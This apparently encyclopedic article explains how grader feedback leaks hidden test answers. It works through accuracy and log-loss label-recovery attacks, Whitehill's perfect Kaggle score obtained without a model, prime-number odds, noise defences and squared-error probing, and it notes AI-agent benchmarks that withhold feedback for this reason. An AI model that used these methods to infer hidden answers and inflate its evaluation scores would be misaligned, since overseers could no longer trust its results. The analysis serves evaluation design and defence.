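# How grader feedback reveals hidden test answers

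## What a grader's answer gives away

Machine-learning competitions, programming contests, university courses and benchmarks for AI agents all rely on automatic grading, in which a program marks the work. In most of them, the program compares each submission with answers that the submitter should not see, then returns a score, a verdict, an error message or a running time. This feedback depends on the hidden answers, so it carries some information about them. Someone who submits often enough can work out some of the answers, and sometimes all of them, without opening the file that holds them.

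Suppose a grader has the key to ten yes/no questions and reports only how many answers a submission got right. A submitter answers "yes" to all ten and scores 6, then changes only the first answer to "no" and resubmits. The score rises to 7 if the correct first answer is "no" and falls to 5 if it is "yes". Eight more submissions, each changing one answer from the original, reveal answers two to nine. The original score shows that six of the correct answers are "yes", which determines the tenth, so ten submissions reveal the whole key.

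The *grader* is the program that compares a submission with hidden answers and reports a result. Its *hidden expectations* are the labels, expected outputs or target values it compares against. In the case above, they are ten labels. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding test that expects the string "ace", which a new language feature should return when it takes every second letter of "abcdef". *Feedback* is everything the submitter can observe after a submission, including error text and running time, whether or not the organiser considers it a result. A *query* is one submission together with its feedback. A *probing submission* is made to learn about the hidden answers rather than to solve the task, such as one that flips a single answer purely to see how the count changes.

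Probing is easy in machine-learning competitions because a valid submission is just a list of labels, one for each test item, as Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder*. The submitter doesn't have to use a model to produce the list. The usual score, accuracy, is the number of correct labels, counted as in the ten-answer case, divided by the number of items. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) treats this count as the number of positions where the submitted list agrees with an unknown pattern.

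### Reading, tampering and inferring

People often lump this kind of inference together with two other ways of getting undeserved credit, reading the answer file and tampering with the grader. All three already existed in programming contests by 2006. Forišek's *Security of Programming Contest Systems*, published that year, catalogued attacks on the automatic judges of events such as the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, and listed each of the three separately.

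Forišek's example of reading was an imagined one-line submission that makes the compiler include the author's own solution. The tampering example came from a real system, where a contestant's program printed nothing and left behind a fake copy of the file-comparison tool. The judge then ran the fake, which copied the correct output into place, reported no differences and deleted itself.

Both tricks need a hole in the system, which an organiser can close, but inference works without one. The contestant submits through the normal page, and the judge runs as designed and sends the reply specified in the rules, which depends on secret test data. Forišek classed this under *covert channels*, a computer security term for communication by means the system's designer did not intend. The wider term is *side channel*, which covers any route by which secret information escapes through a system's observable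 behaviour rather than through access to the secret itself.

The distinction matters because the defences differ. Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, a framework for testing coding agents that runs the agent's code in one environment and keeps the expected answers with a trusted component outside it. That separation stops the agent from reading the answers or forging the verdict. Separation alone would not prevent the leak in the ten-answer case, where a perfectly isolated grader reported the correct count. SplitBench prevents that kind of leak by reporting results only to the benchmark's operator, so the agent gets no feedback from evaluation.

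### Public and private test sets

Competitions usually cannot go that far, since a live ranking is much of their appeal, so they divide the hidden test set instead. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe how Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, does this. Kaggle splits the test items into a public and a private part, shuffles the two together and releases them all without labels. Contestants predict every item and should not be able to tell which part an item belongs to. The server scores both parts at each submission but shows only the public score. Kaggle reveals the private scores at the end and uses them to decide the winner.

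Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes the same arrangement for that company's competitions. The proportions vary. In one challenge, Zindi (2025) put 30% of the test set in the public part and 70% in the private part. The use of the private part also varies. In *Will there be a hidden private test set*, an organiser on the DrivenData platform told wdong that the public and private parts together determine the winners. Under that rule, labels a contestant recovered from the public part would still help to win the prize.

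The split limits the value of leaked answers but doesn't stop the leak. Blum and Hardt make a similar complaint, that a private ranking does not make the public one accurate. Private test sets can also leak answers. ARC Prize, a competition built on abstract reasoning puzzles, kept a set of 100 evaluation tasks private, but by 2024 it had reported about 10,000 scores on them. In *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) cite the organisers' acknowledgement of the risk and describe repeated scoring on a fixed test set as a slow information leak. *Held-out tests*, in the strict sense, give the submitter no feedback and check whether a result carries over.

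A leak can do two kinds of damage. *Reconstruction* means recovering particular hidden answers, exactly or with high confidence, as in the ten-answer case. *Adaptive overfitting* means raising a score on a reused test set by following its feedback, without a matching gain on fresh data. Roelofs and colleagues measure it as the loss (error) a model would have on the whole population of cases minus its loss on the test set. Someone who tries 500 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best public score has probably overfitted a little, but could not name one hidden label. A careful person with no bad intentions can overfit this way, but reconstruction rarely happens by accident. A contestant who reconstructs every public label and submits them gets a perfect public score and no improvement on the private part.

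### Counting the bits

Counting the possible replies gives a limit on both kinds of damage. If each reply can take *m* different values, *q* queries can produce at most *m* to the power *q* different runs of replies, and a submitter cannot tell apart more answer keys than that. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely, so each reply carries at most log₂(*m*) bits and *q* queries carry at most *q* × log₂(*m*) bits. A key of *n* yes/no answers is one of 2 to the power *n* possibilities, so recovering any such key with certainty takes at least *n* / log₂(*m*) queries.

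For a test set of 1,000 yes/no labels, the arithmetic gives:

| Feedback | Possible values | Bits per query, at most | Queries needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Number correct out of 1,000 | 1,001 | 9.97 | 101 |
| Score from 0 to 1, five decimals | 100,001 | 16.61 | 61 |

The last row applies only to a score that can take all those values. Accuracy on 1,000 items moves in steps of 0.001, so the fourth and fifth decimals are always zero and printing them reveals nothing extra. Log-loss averages the negative logarithm of the probability that a submission gave to each correct label. Since the submitter chooses those probabilities, the extra digits of a log-loss score can carry information.

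A benchmark that returns a separate count out of 100 for each of ten tasks can release up to 67 bits per query, compared with 10 if it returns only the overall total. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied leaderboards that must track the best model under any weighting of several criteria. They proved that, in the worst case, the required test set grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it is as large as unrestricted adaptive questioning would require. They leave open how often ordinary model development runs into this problem.

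Counting a grader's possible replies gives a limit on overfitting as well as on reconstruction. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) considers an analyst whose next step depends on earlier results from the same data. If *k* bits are enough to describe those results, the next step has at most 2 to the power *k* possible starting points. If the step misleads with probability β from each fixed starting point, then the chance of being misled when the starting point depends on the data is at most 2 to the power *k* times β. With β at one in a million, ten bits of earlier feedback raise this limit to about one in a thousand. Twenty bits raise it above 1, where it no longer guarantees anything. Blum and Hardt used a similar count to prove that a leaderboard stays accurate if it updates only when a submission beats the previous best by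 a set margin. Most rounds then repeat the old score, so the whole history can be described in few bits.

All of these figures are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less, partly because the possible replies are rarely equally likely. A random guess at 1,000 balanced labels nearly always scores around 500, so the count gives about 6 bits on average, not 10. The shortfall is proportionally larger for a verdict that passes only a perfect submission. On the ten-answer key, a first "fail" rules out one candidate in 1,024, and the verdict gives about a hundredth of a bit on average.

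There may also be no set of queries that gets close to the limit. In the ten-answer case, three queries aren't always enough, even though each count has eleven possible values and three counts can therefore come out in 1,331 ways, more than the 1,024 possible keys. If the first count is 5, then 252 keys remain, and two further counts can separate at most 121 of them. Flipping one answer at a time is even less efficient, because each flip has only two possible outcomes and so yields at most one bit. Even when the replies determine the key, computing it from them can be a hard problem.

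For the ARC Prize tasks, the scores could reveal at most roughly 67,000 bits of information, treating each score as a count out of 100. This figure is not an estimate of what leaked, because it assumes that one party sees every score and designs every submission to extract as much as possible.

Prior knowledge, however, reduces the number of queries needed, because it leaves less to find out while the feedback's capacity stays the same. If a submitter knows only that nine labels in ten are "no", each label holds about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The total for 1,000 labels is then about 470 bits instead of 1,000, and the minimum number of count queries drops from 101 to 48. A model that is already right nine times out of ten helps about as much. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) notes that a score can reveal particular labels or merely narrow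 the set of possible labelings. It also describes an earlier simulation with 100 test items, in which an attacker who already knew 90% of the labels recovered the rest with high accuracy from a curve of true and false positive rates.

In coursework, a solver with enough prior knowledge may not need answers leaked by the grader. The quantum-programming exercises in *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments* (2026) had reference answers that students could not see, but ChatGPT derived correct answers from the public specification.

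Forišek had already stated that the more information a contestant receives from a contest verdict, the more secret bits a single submission can retrieve. The paper's appendix has a short function that sends seven bits through one reply by choosing among four ways for the program to end and 32 amounts of memory to use. This gives 128 combinations, or 2 to the power 7, as the counting rule predicts. Forišek warned that with enough such bits, a contestant could write an incorrect program that still passes the given tests, most easily where the answer is yes or no. For some types of contest, Forišek saw no way to prevent this, only ways to limit it through good test data and care over what the judge reports. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021), a later survey of attacks on contest graders, also discusses covert channels.

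### Why graders report anything at all

A grader that gives no feedback reveals nothing about the hidden answers. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a coding agent handles 20 successive requests on the same codebase, submits once for each, and never learns the results. The evaluation withholds them because it measures whether an agent can tell that its own work is correct.

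Withholding feedback makes it much harder to learn or to repair a program. A contestant whose program fails wants to know whether it crashed, ran out of time or printed a wrong answer, since each calls for a different repair. Forišek's function encoded its message in those same differences. Detailed feedback can also do too much of the student's work. The Qiskit homework study warns that a single exact error message may let a student complete a near-solution with no conceptual effort.

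*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (Shrivastava, 2026) proposes a compromise for university assignments. The course server scores each program in full on a hidden benchmark but releases only a restricted version of the result, for a fixed number of queries. It may return an overall pass or fail, a coarse score band or a leaderboard position, but should not return hidden inputs or outputs, or labels or errors for individual test cases. *Coarsened feedback* is feedback that an organiser deliberately makes less detailed, as here. Shrivastava also lists using server feedback to form hypotheses as a skill that a course should reward.

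Withholding the labels of individual cases is not enough by itself to keep the answers hidden. The ten-answer grader reported only totals and still revealed answers. Shrivastava allows for this by saying that an assignment has failed and needs a new design if a test team using only AI can infer the hidden workload from the permitted feedback and use it to earn extra credit.

Contestants can query the grader for honest or dishonest reasons, so the IOI judges how they use what they learn. Under the scientific committee's interpretation of the rule, described in *ISC procedures and policies* (Łącki, 2022), contestants may add checks to help debug a program or tune a setting until it runs within the time limit, even if this reveals something about the secret tests. Code that tries to single out a particular test case is highly suspicious. It becomes cheating if the solution would pass significantly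 fewer tests if the organisers replaced them with an equivalent set, such as one generated from a different random seed.

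## Recovering labels from accuracy and log-loss

An attacker who changes one prediction at a time needs 1,000 submissions to recover 1,000 yes/no labels from accuracy, although the counting limit would allow as few as 101. Changing many predictions at once can close much of this gap.

### Labels as coins

Mathematicians know the underlying problem as a puzzle about counterfeit coins. Someone has *n* coins, knows what a genuine coin and a counterfeit weigh, and can weigh any group of coins together on a spring scale. The total weight shows how many counterfeits the group contains, but not which coins they are. The aim is to identify every counterfeit in as few weighings as possible.

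An accuracy score can serve as the scale, with the items whose label is 1 as the counterfeits. A submission of all zeros is correct only on the items whose label is 0, so subtracting its number of correct answers from the total number of items gives the number of ones. The attacker then submits ones for a chosen group and zeros for the rest. Compared with the all-zeros submission, the number of correct answers rises by one for each item in the group whose label is 1 and falls by one for each whose label is 0. Adding the group's size to this change and halving the result gives the number of ones in the group.

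Take five items with the labels 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Four submissions are enough:

| Submission | Items predicted as 1 | Number correct | Ones in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 0 | none | 2 | – |
| 1 1 0 1 0 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 0 1 1 0 | 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 1 1 1 0 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 5. Items 1, 2 and 3 each belong to two of the groups and item 4 belongs to all three, so the sum is odd only if item 4 has label 1. Subtracting item 4's label from each group's count leaves one 1 between items 1 and 2, one between items 1 and 3, and none between items 2 and 3. Item 1 therefore has label 1, and items 2 and 3 have label 0. The first submission got two items right, so the key has three ones, and the third must be item 5. The same steps decode any other set of five labels.

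Three submissions aren't always enough, for the same reason as with the ten-answer key. A first count of 2 leaves ten possible keys, and two more counts can distinguish at most nine, even if the attacker chooses each submission after seeing the previous replies.

For large test sets, the best schemes need about 2*n*/log₂(*n*) submissions, roughly twice the counting limit of *n*/log₂(*n* + 1). Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space*, explains the factor of two with an argument from Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi. For a random key, most counts fall within a range whose width is proportional to √*n*, so each count carries only about ½ log₂(*n*) bits. In the 1960s, Bernt Lindström and, independently, David Cantor and William Mills found schemes that come arbitrarily close to the 2*n*/log₂(*n*) limit as *n* grows.

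One of Lindström's schemes identifies *k* × 2^(*k*−1) coins with 2^*k* − 1 groups. With *k* = 2, it uses three groups for four coins, as in the example, where the all-zeros submission then determined the fifth label. With *k* = 8, it uses 255 groups for 1,024 coins. Adding the all-zeros submission gives 256 submissions for 1,025 labels, or about four labels per submission.

All of these groups can be fixed in advance. An attacker who chooses each group based on the earlier counts might need fewer groups. Bshouty's *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale* gives only the weaker lower limit of about *n*/log₂(*n*) for that case. It also gives a scheme that quickly recovers the key from the counts with a Fourier transform.

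Adaptive weighing helps when ones are rare, as in fraud detection. If *d* of the *n* labels are ones, an attacker can find them by repeatedly splitting groups in half, which takes about *d* × log₂(*n*/*d*) weighings. Bshouty's adaptive algorithm tests many of the halves together and needs about 2*d* × log₂(*n*/*d*)/log₂(*d*). For 100 ones among 10,000 labels, the leading terms are about 660 weighings for repeated halving and 200 for Bshouty's algorithm.

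Rounding the accuracy slows these attacks but doesn't stop them. Suppose the grader holds 1,000 labels and shows accuracy to two decimals. Changing one prediction moves the true score by 0.001, which usually leaves the displayed score unchanged. The attacker can get around this by finding a submission at a rounding edge. For example, 505 correct predictions show as 0.51, while 504 show as 0.50. If the attacker starts with 505 correct and changes any single prediction, the display stays at 0.51 if the new prediction is right and drops to 0.50 if it is wrong. The attacker can find an edge in about ten queries with a binary search between two submissions that have different displayed scores. Rounding therefore brings the attack back to about one query per label.

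### How log-loss lets the attacker choose the weights

Accuracy counts every item equally, so an attacker has to test overlapping groups of items, as in the coin-weighing problem. With log-loss, the attacker can choose how much each item's label affects the score through the predicted probabilities.

Suppose a submission assigns item *i* a probability *pᵢ* of having label 1. The item adds −ln *pᵢ* to the total loss if its label is 1, and −ln(1 − *pᵢ*) if its label is 0. The reported loss is the average over *N* items, so multiplying it by *N* recovers the total.

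Now imagine that every label is 0. The total would be

*A* = −[ln(1 − *p₁*) + ln(1 − *p₂*) + … + ln(1 − *p_N*)],

which the attacker can calculate, having chosen all the probabilities. Each item whose label is really 1 adds −ln *pᵢ* instead of −ln(1 − *pᵢ*). That lowers the total by

*wᵢ* = ln(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)),

the *log-odds* of the submitted probability. Therefore

*N* × loss = *A* − (the sum of *wᵢ* over the items whose label is 1).

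The attacker can use the reply to calculate the sum of the log-odds for the items labeled 1. If every possible set of items has a different sum, one reply reveals the whole answer key. For four items, log-odds in the ratio 1:2:4:8 have this property because, as in binary notation, each whole number from 0 to 15 is the sum of exactly one subset of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

With ln 2 as the unit, the four items have odds of 2, 4, 16 and 256, or probabilities of 2/3, 4/5, 16/17 and 256/257. The constant *A* is ln(3 × 5 × 17 × 257), or about 11.0903. If the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1, the grader reports a loss of 0.51986. The attacker multiplies this by four, subtracts the result from *A* to get 9.0109, and divides by ln 2 to get 13. Since 13 = 1 + 4 + 8, items 1, 3 and 4 have label 1. The labels are also the binary digits of 13 (1101) read from right to left.

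On a larger test set, the attacker probes a few items at a time and gives all the others a probability of 1/2. Those other items have log-odds of zero, so each adds the same known amount to the log-loss whatever its label is.

How many labels fit into one query depends on the rounding of the score and on the probabilities that the grader accepts. A probability of exactly 0 could make the loss infinite, so competition graders often impose a minimum such as 10⁻¹⁵, as Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, describes. This caps log-odds at about 34.5 in either direction. At the other end of the scale, the smallest log-odds must still move the average by more than one rounding step. With 1,000 labels and five decimals it has to exceed 0.01, and doubling from just above that leaves room for 12 items below the cap. The same arithmetic for coarser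 rounding gives:

| Decimals shown | Smallest log-odds must exceed | Labels per query | Queries for 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 12 | 84 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 9 | 112 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 167 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 500 |

When log-loss is rounded to one decimal, a single item can no longer move the average by a full rounding step. However, if an attacker makes a near-certain prediction on every item, the log-loss becomes 34.5 times the error rate, and the attacker can use the rounding-edge method for accuracy. Rounding to one decimal instead of five therefore raises the number of queries needed from 84 to about 1,000, but the attacker still recovers the labels exactly.

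### A perfect score without a classifier

Whitehill tried an attack of this kind in 2017 on a live Kaggle competition, the Intel & MobileODT Cervical Cancer Screening contest, in which contestants sorted cervical scans into three categories. During the first stage, the grader reported the log-loss on all 512 test images, with no added noise, up to five times a day.

Whitehill worked through the images in small batches. Each submission contained the recovered labels for images already solved. For images not yet reached, it gave each category a probability of one third, so each of those images added ln 3 to the total loss whatever its label was. Subtracting these known amounts from the reported loss left the current batch's contribution. A computer then tried every possible labeling of the batch (729 for six images) and picked the one whose loss matched.

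With two images and three categories, a submission might assign the categories probabilities of e⁻², e⁻¹ and the remainder for the first image, and e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder for the second. If the grader reports a loss of 3, the first image must belong to the first category and the second image to the second category, because (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and no other combination gives that average.

Labels can be hard to recover because two labelings may produce almost the same loss. In one of Whitehill's examples, the submitted probabilities all differed by at least 0.025, yet two labelings of four images gave losses of about 1.18479 and 1.18488. Rounded to three decimal places, both would be 1.185. Whitehill therefore sampled about 10,000 sets of probabilities at random and kept the set that spaced the losses furthest apart.

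For six images, the best set kept the scores of every pair of labelings at least 0.00152 apart. Rounding a score to five decimals can change it by up to 0.000005, which becomes about 0.0004 when the average over 512 images is scaled up to an average over six. That is less than half the gap, so each rounded score matched only one labeling. For seven images, the search never found a gap above 0.0001, which was too small to tell the labelings apart after rounding.

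A better search could not have improved on this by much. Whitehill proved that for *c* categories, a batch of *m* items and a smallest allowed probability γ, the gap is at most

[ln(1 − (*c* − 1)γ) − ln γ] / (*c*^*m* − 1).

With three categories, the denominator roughly triples for each extra image. With a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and five decimal places, the formula limits batches from this test set to at most ten images.

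Whitehill started with two single-image queries to check the code, then used batches of four images for 30 queries and batches of six for the rest. After fewer than 100 queries, and without training a classifier or downloading the images, Whitehill had a log-loss of 0.00000 and ranked 4th out of 848. Several other entrants had the same score, whether by honest means or not, and Kaggle apparently broke the tie by submission time.

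The second stage used a larger test set. The original 512 images made up a quarter of it and still determined the live ranking, so the perfect score stayed there until the end. The final ranking, which determined the $100,000 in prize money, used the whole set. Whitehill had assigned a probability of one third to every category for the new images and dropped to 225th, still ahead of 623 other contestants. The entry had no information about three quarters of the images, but the recovered labels for the other quarter still counted towards the final score.

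*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2018) advised ranking contestants only on held-out tests. In the workshop version, Whitehill wrote that many organisers had sufficient safeguards, but that some DrivenData competitions still judged contestants on test examples that were available throughout the competition. Whitehill also knew of no competition that used the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's leaderboard that updates only for clear improvements. These remarks describe practice in 2018, so they don't show how many competitions are still open to the attack.

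### When the grader scores an unknown part of the test set

With the more usual public and private split, the attacker doesn't know which items the live score covers. If those items stay the same across queries, the attack needs only a few extra steps.

The attacker first looks for one item that the grader scores. A submission that gives every category the same probability on every item has a loss of exactly ln *c*, whichever items the grader scores. Changing the probabilities for a single item alters the loss only if the grader scores that item. The size of the change depends on how many items the grader scores, because each item's share of an average over 500 is twice its share of an average over 1,000. The attacker works out this total from the size of the change by trying every possible total with every possible label for the changed item.

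The attacker then probes batches as before, but must now search for each item's label and whether the grader scores that item. In this version, recovered labels can't go into later submissions, so the attacker's rank improves only at the end.

Whitehill tested this in simulation, with three categories and 2,048 items, of which the grader scored 512. The simulated attacker probed four items at a time. Over 100 runs at each level of rounding, the average share of correctly inferred labels was:

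| Decimals shown | Labels inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
| 5 | 93.6% |

The table overstates how well rounding to one or two decimals protects the labels, even though the attacker's results look weak against the roughly 33% expected from guessing. The simulated attacker used the same probabilities and batch size at every rounding level, whereas a real one would switch to smaller batches as the score became coarser. At three decimals, an attacker who probed one item at a time could still recover the labels exactly, because the four possible outcomes (three categories, or not scored) can be made to differ by about 0.002 in the average over 512 items. This attack would take about 2,050 queries, compared with about 510 in the simulation.

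### Prime numbers and the single query

Whitehill's method searches for good probabilities by trial and error. Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues at Amazon replaced the search with number theory. Their paper, *On Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020), gave an efficient way to infer all the labels of any test set from log-loss scores. Their main concern was privacy. Auditors sometimes test whether an attacker can tell which people's records were used to train a model. If such a test reports a log-loss, the same method reveals every answer without any attack on the model.

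*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) uses prime numbers as the submitted odds. The first item has odds of 2, the second 3, the third 5, and so on, so an item with the prime *p* gets a probability of *p*/(1 + *p*). Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the attacker can work out the product of the primes for all items whose label is 1 from the reply. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the product identifies those items.

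In the paper's example, the labels are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and the attacker's predictions give label 1 odds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. The reported loss is ln(2304/55)/5, or about 0.747. Adding 1 to each of the odds and multiplying the results gives 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912. Multiplying this by e^(−5 × loss) gives 165. Since 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, items 2, 3 and 5 have label 1. The attacker can decode a longer key the same way, by checking which primes divide the product instead of searching through all possible labelings. For more than two categories, each category gets a different power of the item's prime.

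With unlimited precision, this method recovers the labels of a test set of any size from one query. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested it with ordinary double-precision numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, using 10,000 random answer keys at each length. A single query recovered every label for up to 10 items but never succeeded beyond 47. When they divided the items into batches of five, they recovered every label on simulated test sets of up to 10,000 items and on a set of 25,000 IMDB film reviews. The IMDB set took 5,000 queries and about 53 milliseconds of computing time, though they had not tried to minimise the number of queries.

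The paper's general formula for limited precision is too optimistic. Apart from constant factors, it allows 2^(φ/4)/φ labels per query for φ-bit numbers, or about 1,000 for 64 bits. But a 64-bit reply can take at most 2⁶⁴ values, so it can't reveal more than 64 yes/no labels. The proof shows that the submitted probabilities remain distinct at limited precision, but not that the resulting losses do. The measured figure of 10 labels is a better guide.

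The film-review experiment also assumed that the attacker sees the loss at full precision. On a leaderboard with five decimals, the same 5,000 queries would often leave two possible answers. For example, the products 21 (3 × 7) and 22 (2 × 11) come from different sets of labels, but over 25,000 items their losses differ by only about 0.000002. Doubled log-odds use the available range better than primes. By the arithmetic used for the rounding table, they would reveal eight labels per five-decimal reply, so recovering all 25,000 would take 3,125 queries.

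Some competitions ask for a model instead of a list of predictions, and run it on data that the contestant never sees. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker can hide the chosen probabilities inside a neural network. Two added layers block the input and produce a fixed set of numbers, while the rest of the network can look normal. However, this network gives the same output for every item, so using it against a whole test set would also require a way to tell the items apart.

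### Adding noise to the score

An organiser can add a random error of at most τ in either direction to each score before reporting it. If two labelings have true losses less than 2τ apart, a reported score halfway between them could have come from either, and no method can tell which. If all the possible losses are more than 2τ apart, the one nearest the reported score is always the right one. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is necessary and sufficient to guarantee recovery of the labels from one noisy log-loss score, and their second paper extends the result to other loss functions.

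Doubled log-odds satisfy the condition if the smallest is larger than 2*N*τ. In theory, the attacker can overcome any amount of noise by choosing larger log-odds, but the numbers soon become too large to handle. To recover *N* labels from one query, the largest log-odds must grow in proportion to 2^*N* × *N* × τ, and the first of the two papers proves that no other choice of probabilities avoids this growth.

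With double-precision numbers, one query recovered every label for up to 12 items when the noise was at most 0.01, 8 items when it was at most 0.1, and 6 items when it was at most 1, which is about as large as the loss itself. With more queries, the attack recovered all the labels in the simulations at all three noise levels.

The second paper reports that recovering all 2,201 survival labels for people aboard the *Titanic* took about 220 queries with noise of at most 0.0001, and about 1,100 with noise of up to 1. These figures are for the Itakura-Saito loss, not log-loss. The Itakura-Saito loss contains 1/*p* as well as the logarithm of *p*, so a tiny probability can raise the score by far more than the noise does. With log-loss over all 2,201 items and noise of up to 1, recovering even one label would require a prediction with log-odds above 4,402, and double-precision numbers can't represent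 odds that large.

In a competition that sets a minimum for predicted probabilities, noise protects the labels much better than these experiments suggest. If log-odds can't exceed 34.5, one label changes the average log-loss by at most 34.5/*N*. For 1,000 labels, if noise can shift the score by about 0.017, the attacker has no guarantee of recovering even one label, however many queries are available. Noise this large also keeps honest contestants from seeing small improvements in their scores.

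That result assumes the errors always fall in the way least helpful to the attacker, and random errors don't. If the organiser draws new noise for every reply, the attacker can submit the same predictions repeatedly and average the scores. Averaging 400 replies reduces the typical error to a twentieth of its original size. Giving identical submissions identical noise does little to prevent this, since the attacker can change an unimportant digit each time. How well noise protects the labels therefore depends on how many queries the organiser allows.

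Aggarwal and colleagues recommend *differential privacy* as the rigorous version of this defence. It requires enough noise that changing any one label hardly alters the probability of any reply, and the noise must increase with the number of replies. Log-loss needs about 35 times as much noise as accuracy for the same protection, because changing one label can move it by up to 34.5/*N*, compared with 1/*N* for accuracy. An organiser could reduce the noise needed by accepting only probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, which limits the change in log-loss to about 4.6/*N*.

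### Altering the labels or scoring a random subset

The first 2021 paper ends by suggesting two other defences, but doesn't test either. One is *randomised response*, a technique Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 to help people answer embarrassing survey questions. The organiser flips some labels at random before computing the score, so a recovered label might not be the true one.

Randomly flipping labels protects the privacy of the people behind them better than it protects a competition. Suppose the organiser flips each label with a probability of 10%, once, before the competition opens. The attack still recovers all the altered labels, and about 90% of them match the real ones, so the attacker gets accurate predictions without building a model. Drawing new flips for every query protects the labels even less, because the attacker can probe each label five times and take the majority answer,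 which is wrong less than 1% of the time.

Randomised response also distorts log-loss for honest contestants. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 incurs a log-loss of 6.9 on that item if the organiser has flipped the label. Contestants would get better scores by capping their probabilities at 90%, even on items where they are almost certain.

The other suggestion is to score each submission on a random part of the test set. If that part never changes, Whitehill's method for unknown subsets applies. An attacker can also recover a label by giving one item a probability of 0.99 and all the others 1/2. If the grader leaves that item out, the loss is exactly ln 2, or about 0.693. If the grader includes it, the loss is lower when the label is 1 and higher when the label is 0, whatever the size of the part. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that an attacker who doesn't know the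 size can't put a limit on the error, but this attack doesn't need one. If the grader draws a new random quarter of the items for each query, the attacker needs four queries per label on average.

The same defence works much better for accuracy, where every prediction is right or wrong and the attacker cannot submit a neutral 1/2. If a grader scores a new random half of 1,000 items each time, the score of a submission that gets 500 of the 1,000 right will typically vary by about 0.016 from one reply to the next. Changing one prediction moves the expected score by only 0.001, so the attacker would need hundreds of repetitions to read one label this way.

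## Recovering answers from ranking and regression scores

Accuracy and log-loss suit tasks with a fixed set of labels. Many competitions instead ask for numbers, such as prices or waiting times, or judge only how a contestant orders the items. Their graders use other formulas, and the formula largely determines how much an attacker can learn from the score.

### Probing one number at a time

A common score for numeric predictions is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the true values. The attacker first submits zero for every item, then changes the prediction for one item to some number *c*. If that item's true value is *y*, its squared error was *y*² and is now (*c* − *y*)², or *c*² − 2*cy* + *y*². The total squared error therefore changes by

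*c*² − 2*cy*.

The attacker chose *c*, so *y* is the only unknown:

*y* = (*c*² − change in total) / 2*c*.

With 1,000 items, a submission of all zeros might score 36.000. If the attacker changes one prediction to 100 and the score becomes 44.600, the total squared error has risen by 8,600. The true value for that item is (10,000 − 8,600)/200, or 7.

If the true values are whole numbers from 0 to 9, one submission can reveal several of them. Changing one item's prediction to 100 and another's to 1,000 adds 1,010,000 to the total and subtracts twice (100*y*₁ + 1,000*y*₂). If the sum in parentheses is 4,700, the two values are 7 and 4. This is the doubled log-odds method with powers of ten instead of powers of two.

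Rounding limits the one-item probe, but by very different amounts for different scores. The *root mean squared error* (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared error. The *mean absolute error* (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them. For the 1,000 items above, with scores rounded to three decimals, the recovered value could be wrong by up to:

| Score | Probe with *c* = 100 | Probe with *c* = 10,000 |
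|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| RMSE | 0.06 | 0.016 |
| MAE | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Squared error multiplies the hidden value *y* by 2*c*, where *c* is the probe prediction, so a larger *c* makes *y* easier to recover from a rounded score. Taking the square root cancels most of that advantage. With MAE, changing a prediction from 0 to any *c* above *y* changes the total error by *c* − 2*y*, so a larger *c* doesn't help. An organiser can also weaken the squared-error probe by rejecting predictions outside a plausible range.

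Another common score, R², divides the squared error by the spread of the true values, which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker can work out the spread by making one extra submission with a different *c* for the same item, and after that again needs only one query per item.

### Fitting a blend to ratings nobody has seen

The same algebra works when a submission changes every prediction at once. In the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, contestants predicted how many stars customers had given to films. Netflix offered $1 million for an RMSE 10% below that of its own system, Cinematch. According to *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009), the hidden data held 2,817,131 ratings, split randomly into two halves. Netflix used one half, the quiz set, to calculate the public score, which it reported to four decimals, and the other half, the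 test set, to decide the winner.

One-item probes were useless here if predictions stayed between one and five stars, because changing one prediction among 1.4 million would move a good entry's RMSE by less than 0.00001. But a team with many models wanted to know how much weight to give each one, which didn't require knowing any individual rating.

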